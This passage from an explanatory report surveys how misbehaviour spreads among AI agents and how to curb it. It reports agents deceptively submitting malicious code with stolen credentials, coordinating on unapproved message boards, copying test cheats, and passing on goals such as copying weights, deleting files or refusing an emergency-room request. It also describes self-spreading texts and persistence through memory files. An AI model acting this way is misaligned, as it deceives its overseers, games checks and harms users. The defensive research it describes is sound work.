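Within those limits, the records are fairly complete. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and they estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. However, some transcripts contain false entries that the agents made while testing their tampering tools. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the other examples are paraphrases.

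Reading the transcripts was a larger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse them, using about $400,000 worth of computing. Sol made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

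These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from the board itself, and agents that reused shared code left traces of it in many transcripts. The findings about the agents' motives depend much more on Sol's judgement. If Sol was too charitable, it may have overstated how often the agents acted to help others.

### Other agents that found each other

Agents have also contacted each other without permission outside the Hugging Face attack. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the attack had been setting up various improvised message boards since at least May. There have been similar reports about other companies' agents.

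One such case occurred during hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute announced in August 2026 that the model had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. According to Anderson, agents in separate test runs also used public code repositories to coordinate, and some used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created.

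This shows that unapproved coordination isn't limited to OpenAI's models. But using another agent's account gives an agent a resource; it doesn't show that the agent picked up a goal or became less scrupulous. Anderson thinks these agents, too, were probably misbehaving before they found one another, and considers the case less serious than OpenAI's. Anthropic probably also trains its models to work in teams, but Anderson had no confirmation of this. If it doesn't, OpenAI's explanation would look less complete.

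Agents can also do harm together without learning anything from one another. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to other Claude agents. Those agents could do their part without seeing any misconduct to copy.

By contrast, Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that self-propagating ideas had spread very successfully on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, although they found several attempts. Moltbook had tens of thousands of agents interacting at its peak, many more than OpenAI's board, and people could easily plant messages there. The search could have missed agents that adopted an idea without posting about it, but without reposts the idea wouldn't have spread far on Moltbook.

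Persuasion alone failed on the researchers' imitation of the site. They had moderate success with only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and only after adding conventional malware. The malware overwrote the instruction file of any agent that ran it, so the agent no longer had to be persuaded to keep the message.

Differences between the two networks could explain why so much more spread among OpenAI's agents than on Moltbook. OpenAI's agents mostly ran on the same model and faced the same kind of obstacle. Each had a strong reason to read what the others had found, because a post on their board might contain code that solved its problem. A planted post on Moltbook usually contains a request to take up something unrelated to the agent's work. OpenAI's agents had also been trained to cooperate with other agents, while Moltbook's ran on many people's computers with widely varying instructions. Nobody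 has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

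## What reduces the spread?

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but a shared software service let them leave messages for one another. When the company replaced the service and erased the messages, agents soon set up another message board. Deleting bad content achieves little if the connection that carried it remains. Operators can cut such connections, make agents less likely to act on what they read, control what goes into memory, or return affected agents to normal sooner. Researchers have tested some measures of each kind, usually one at a time and against one kind of content.

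### Cutting connections between agents

Developers often run each agent in a separate container with its own files and programs, but this may not stop the agents from communicating. Wu and colleagues checked 14 publicly available setups for testing agents on coding, web browsing, phone apps and business software. They read the source code and ran five small tests.

The assumption was wrong for mini-SWE-agent because Docker, the program that creates its containers, connects them all to one network by default. Wu and colleagues could therefore read data in one container from another. Setting the receiving container's network to "none" blocked this, and the container could still run programs locally. Harbor, another system for running such tests, creates a separate network for each project, and the same kind of request timed out there.

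Agents can also share information through applications, above the level of the network. Some web-browsing tests give different runs the same website and accounts, so an agent could leave text for another that starts after it has finished. Wu and colleagues found this possible path in the source code but did not show agents using it. They also note that the same benchmark can run on several systems with different connections, so an operator can't tell from its name whether the agents are isolated. They recommend writing a random marker from one run and checking whether another run, including a later one, can read it.

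Switching off the network suits tests in which agents need nothing from outside. It also blocks web pages and software downloads, so it would not have suited OpenAI's agents, which had to install software. Giving each of those agents a separate network would not have helped if they could all still reach the shared service, because they left their messages there.

Agents that build on one another's code can't work in isolation. For them, Wu and colleagues suggest three untested measures: labelling each message with its sender, separating reported facts from instructions, and requiring new authorisation before any action with serious consequences. Verifying the sender isn't enough, because a trusted agent may already have adopted the bad behaviour.

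A less drastic option is to remove bad work from the record that agents read. In Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer, about a third of agents cheated after reading cheats that the reviewer had nearly always rejected. The agents could read these cheats because the rejected code stayed in the record. Deleting that code should prevent agents from copying it, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

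### A warning about mind viruses

The most effective defence in any of these experiments was a single paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the end of SOUL.md, the file that describes an agent's character and goals. It described mind viruses as "patterns of thought or goals that attempt to spread themselves" and instructed the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent. The researchers used their first version of the paragraph, and it stopped all four action texts from spreading, including the one that got agents to delete users' files.

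They then tried to defeat the warning by running their search for effective texts for 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5, testing more than 150 texts against warned agents. The model that rewrote the texts could read the conversations in which earlier texts had failed. No text spread beyond one hop. Most failed to persuade even the first agent, and in a few cases an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. The most successful text persuaded one agent about 5% of the time. It presented a cryptocurrency slogan as a way to check that files had survived a memory wipe, and it presented the request to copy the slogan as a tip between engineers.

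According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the warning worked because texts without a clear request to pass them on died out on their own, while texts with such a request matched the description in the warning. The warning therefore worked even against texts written after the researchers added it, but those texts all spread in the way it described.

Other content spreads without any such request. A cheat in a shared folder is only working code, and the number that made agents favour lions contained no instructions for later agents. Nobody has tested the mind virus warning against either, and given why it succeeded, there is little reason to expect it to work on them. Papadopoulos and colleagues also accept that a jailbreak, meaning text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, might get past the warning. A defender could then reword it, but only after noticing the attack.

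The warning may also make agents refuse harmless requests. "Install the new version and tell the others" is an ordinary message in a software team but has the same form as a mind virus. One warned agent told a colleague that it had flagged a message as a possible mind virus, then apologised in case the message had been a genuine test. The experiments measured how far the texts spread, so they don't show how often warned agents would refuse harmless requests.

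### Warnings from honest colleagues

Warnings from other agents can also reduce cheating. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, the warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two.

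The warning worked much less well after the system had accepted the cheat. With the same warning in the chat, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. Vaid therefore suggests that systems should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the system accepts it. Operators can still reverse an acceptance later, but most agents in the audit experiment copied the cheat anyway.

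An honest agent's note in the shared record explaining why it had given up on the task made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it. This might mean that agents overlook warnings in files, but the cheat was also labelled "accepted", which made chat warnings ineffective too. A heading that described the record as purely informational also had little effect, reducing GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 86% to 80%.

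In networks of 256 agents where nobody posted warnings, the share of tested agents that were cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings, it was 12% after the same three rounds. The warnings seem to have stopped cheating from growing without removing existing cheating. Conditions favoured the warnings, because a quarter of the agents in each network were honest ones planted for the experiment.

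A warning of this kind can't help until an agent has noticed the problem. It is also specific to one test and one rule, so it offers no obvious protection against a different trick. The experiments included no false warnings, so they don't show whether a dishonest agent could use the chat to discredit good work.

### Reminding an agent of its character

Chang and colleagues found that repeating an agent's original instructions before every turn often made its drift towards antisocial behaviour worse. They tested this in three-player games, where some models became more antisocial after playing with a malicious opponent. Repetition seemed a natural remedy because a long conversation may weaken the influence of the original instructions.

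They had more success with a method they call steering with implicit traits. Before the game, they gave the player a questionnaire and picked the traits for which it agreed with at least 85% of the statements. During the game, they repeated its instructions together with one or more of those statements, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." The table gives some of the larger changes in trait scores, in percentage points, after games with one malicious and one benevolent opponent.

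| Model and trait | No reminder | Instructions repeated | Instructions and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, agreeableness | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, psychopathy | +35 | +46 | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, belief that ends justify means | +31 | +37 | +20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Machiavellianism | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, psychopathy | +1 | +11 | −13 |

Adding the traits gave better results than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 combinations of model and trait, though some antisocial drift remained, as in the third row. The trait reminders did not seem to make the players win less often, since three of the four models won more often with them than with repeated instructions alone.

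Chang and colleagues think that repetition failed because a model's good traits are mostly absent from its instructions. The wording of these instructions may matter more. They began "You are a competitive game player", so each repetition was another instruction to compete. Repeating instructions to be honest might have had the opposite effect.

The success of the trait reminders is also hard to interpret, because the researchers took them from the same set of questions they used to measure the traits. Repeatedly reminding a model that it values kindness may affect its questionnaire answers without affecting how it behaves. The method also preserves whatever character an agent starts with, so it is only useful if that character is good.

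### False memories of refusing

Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemical facility where one compromised agent could pass malicious instructions to the rest. They "vaccinated" agents by inserting a false memory of handling such an instruction safely. This defence uses in-context learning, since the memory gives the agent an example of refusing.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports results for two versions of the vaccine. In the passive version, the agent remembered refusing a malicious instruction, and in the active version it also remembered warning its colleagues. The facility avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs without a defence, 83.3% with the passive vaccine and 90.0% with the active one. The active vaccine cut the failure rate by more than half, from 23.3% to 10%.

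The researchers also tested whether the defences made agents less willing to accept harmless but unusual requests from colleagues. Agents accepted about 87% of these requests with or without a vaccine. Yet Peigné and colleagues conclude that their defences, which also included two general safety instructions, tended to reduce collaboration. The instructions may account for most of that reduction, since *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that the vaccines did better than instructions alone at keeping agents both safe and helpful.

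### Checking memory, or taking it away

A defence that works during a conversation may fail if an agent has already left a bad goal for a later session. Das and colleagues tested two ways to stop such goals from carrying over, in runs where the first agent's instructions stated the bad goal explicitly. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 screened each note before it entered memory, and the system discarded notes that the model judged adversarial. In the other, the agents had no memory tool. Across the same 156 combinations of scenario and model, a later agent carried out the goal in 71% of runs with no defence, 34% when notes were screened and 11% without the memory tool.

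The auditor caught plainly harmful goals more often than subtle ones. In the larger set of runs, it reduced the success rate from 48% to 14% for plainly harmful goals, such as copying the agent's weights elsewhere, but only from 68% to 40% for goals that were wrong mainly in context. It was given only the text of the note, so it could easily mistake a rule like the one about deleting wikis for a sensible precaution. A stricter auditor would catch more of these notes but would probably also discard more of the useful lessons.

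Removing the memory tool did not bring the rate to zero because the agents could still save files that remained for the next session. The first agents wrote the goal into a file in 74% of sessions, under names such as "handover.md" and "STANDING_PRACTICE.md". Most attempts failed at the next step, when the later agent had to find and open the file during unrelated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the goal to a file in all 20 scenarios but acted on it in only 6. Gemini 3.6 Flash still passed on its goals in all but one of the scenarios where it had done so with the memory tool.

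The 11% figure may be too low, because Das and colleagues reused prompts they had developed for agents with a memory tool. Removing memory also has an obvious drawback, and an operator can't easily remove files as well, because a coding agent needs them.

Automatic loading seems to matter more than storage. In the mind virus experiments, too, carriers that saved a text in SOUL.md infected the next agent far more often than carriers that saved it in another file. An operator could therefore let agents keep notes but stop them from editing any file that the program loads into their instructions. Neither study tested this restriction, and texts could still spread through ordinary files.

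Das and colleagues would rather check what an agent does with a note than try to recognise every bad note. In the wiki scenario, deleting the team's runbooks was not part of the routine work the user had asked for, wherever the idea came from. A permission system could compare each risky action with the current request and block any that the request doesn't justify. Das and colleagues haven't tested this either, and warn that an agent might learn to get round such checks.

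### Curing an affected agent

Some defences help agents that have already adopted undesirable behaviour. In the mind virus experiments, warned agents often persuaded carriers to rewrite their own SOUL.md. One cured agent replaced the harmful text with a description of how it had been tricked and a reminder to "prefer skepticism over efficiency". Because SOUL.md loads at the start of every session, the cure could last as long as the infection would have. In Das and colleagues' study, the Gemini agent protected its successors in much the same way when it labelled a stored goal as malicious.

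An operator can't count on another agent to stop the spread. Wu and colleagues propose that, once a monitor detects a bad behaviour, the operator should stop the affected agents' outgoing messages, withdraw permission for their pending actions, and isolate or reset them. The agents should have no control over the monitor or its logs. If a reset clears only the context, the agent could pick up the behaviour again from any notes or files that remain.

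### Models that resist

Some models need no added defence against particular kinds of content. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the action texts from its own SOUL.md. Papadopoulos and colleagues think Sonnet behaves as if it always had their warning in its instructions.

A drawback of this resistance is that it seems to apply to self-replication in general, even when the content is harmless. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to develop harmless action texts that would spread on Sonnet, and failed.

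Sonnet's immunity to mind viruses also doesn't protect it from other influences. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the same model usually acted unsafely after reading overbroad notes from its own earlier work, which contained no request to spread anything. An operator who chose Sonnet for this immunity would still have to manage the risk from notes in its memory.

### One cooperative agent in a team

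Good behaviour can spread between agents too. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained one agent to persuade its teammates to cooperate in the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five choose between cooperating and defecting for ten rounds. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In a single round, a team therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other team does, though both would do better by cooperating throughout. Before each choice, the team members give their views in turn and then vote.

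To produce the training data, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi K2, play 10,000 games. They kept only the cases where it cooperated and gave reasons based on everyone's welfare, even after the other team had betrayed it. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on these arguments. In scenarios that the training had not covered, teams of untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, while teams with one trained agent and four untrained ones cooperated in 62.2%.

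One trained Qwen agent also raised cooperation in teams running on Llama-3.1-8B, from about 65% to 92%. Its effect on teams running on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B was smaller and less consistent. Training may not be necessary, since an untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro instructed to promote cooperation did better than the trained Qwen agent.

To test whether the arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues ran a version in which the trained agents could announce their votes but not explain them.

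| Trained agents in a team of five | Cooperation when they could argue | Cooperation when they could only announce a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The first row supports the view that arguments caused much of the spread. The last two rows are puzzling because three agents are a majority of five, so their team would have cooperated in every round if all three had kept voting to cooperate. Either silence changed the trained agents' own votes or the figure includes teams without a trained majority. In both cases, the drop can't be due only to the untrained agents hearing fewer arguments.

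The researchers also replaced the trained agents with untrained ones after a team had settled into cooperation. They found that cooperation depended partly, but not entirely, on the trained agents' presence. An operator who relied on this method might therefore have to keep the trained agents in place.

Adding trained agents to a group also works less well when agents talk only in pairs. *Alignment Propagation*, a shorter account of the same research by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, reports that trained agents had to make up about half of such a group to shift its behaviour, compared with a fifth when everyone heard every argument. Their best-known result from paired trading is a success rate of 91.5% when every agent was trained, compared with 21.6% when none was. This shows that the training carried over to a new game, but not that cooperation spread between agents.

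These experiments also don't show that a cooperative agent could stop another agent from cheating. The cooperative agent's teammates had to choose between two permitted moves, and cooperation was in the teams' joint interest. Vaid's agents, by contrast, had broken tests and a working shortcut, so an honest colleague could only advise them to accept failure.

### Resistance and correction

Several of these defences work only because agents are influenced by one another. Vaid's agents cheated less after a warning from another agent, carriers of mind viruses accepted a cure from an agent they had just met, and Qwen agents changed their votes after hearing an argument. Training an agent to ignore its peers would make it harder to corrupt, but would also make these defences less effective.

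An attacker could also imitate the cure by telling a healthy agent what a warned agent tells a carrier, that its instruction file is compromised and should be rewritten. After its cure, the agent described above also wrote that it should assume its own files could be compromised and consult other agents when unsure. This is sensible after an infection, but it makes the agent more dependent on whoever answers.

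None of these studies tested whether agents that resist their peers also become less willing to accept correction from their users. The closest is Peigné and colleagues' test with unusual requests, in which vaccinated agents remained about as cooperative as before. But those requests came from other agents, and the test didn't include telling an agent it had made a mistake.

Wu and colleagues' proposals suggest that an agent could limit the conflict by using what others report without treating it as permission. If warned that a test is faulty, it could check the test and tell the user, but it would need the user's authority before doing anything outside its task. The agent would still have to judge some warnings for itself, because excessive caution can be as harmful as recklessness. In one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, the bad goal that passed through memory was to refuse a verified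 request from an emergency room.
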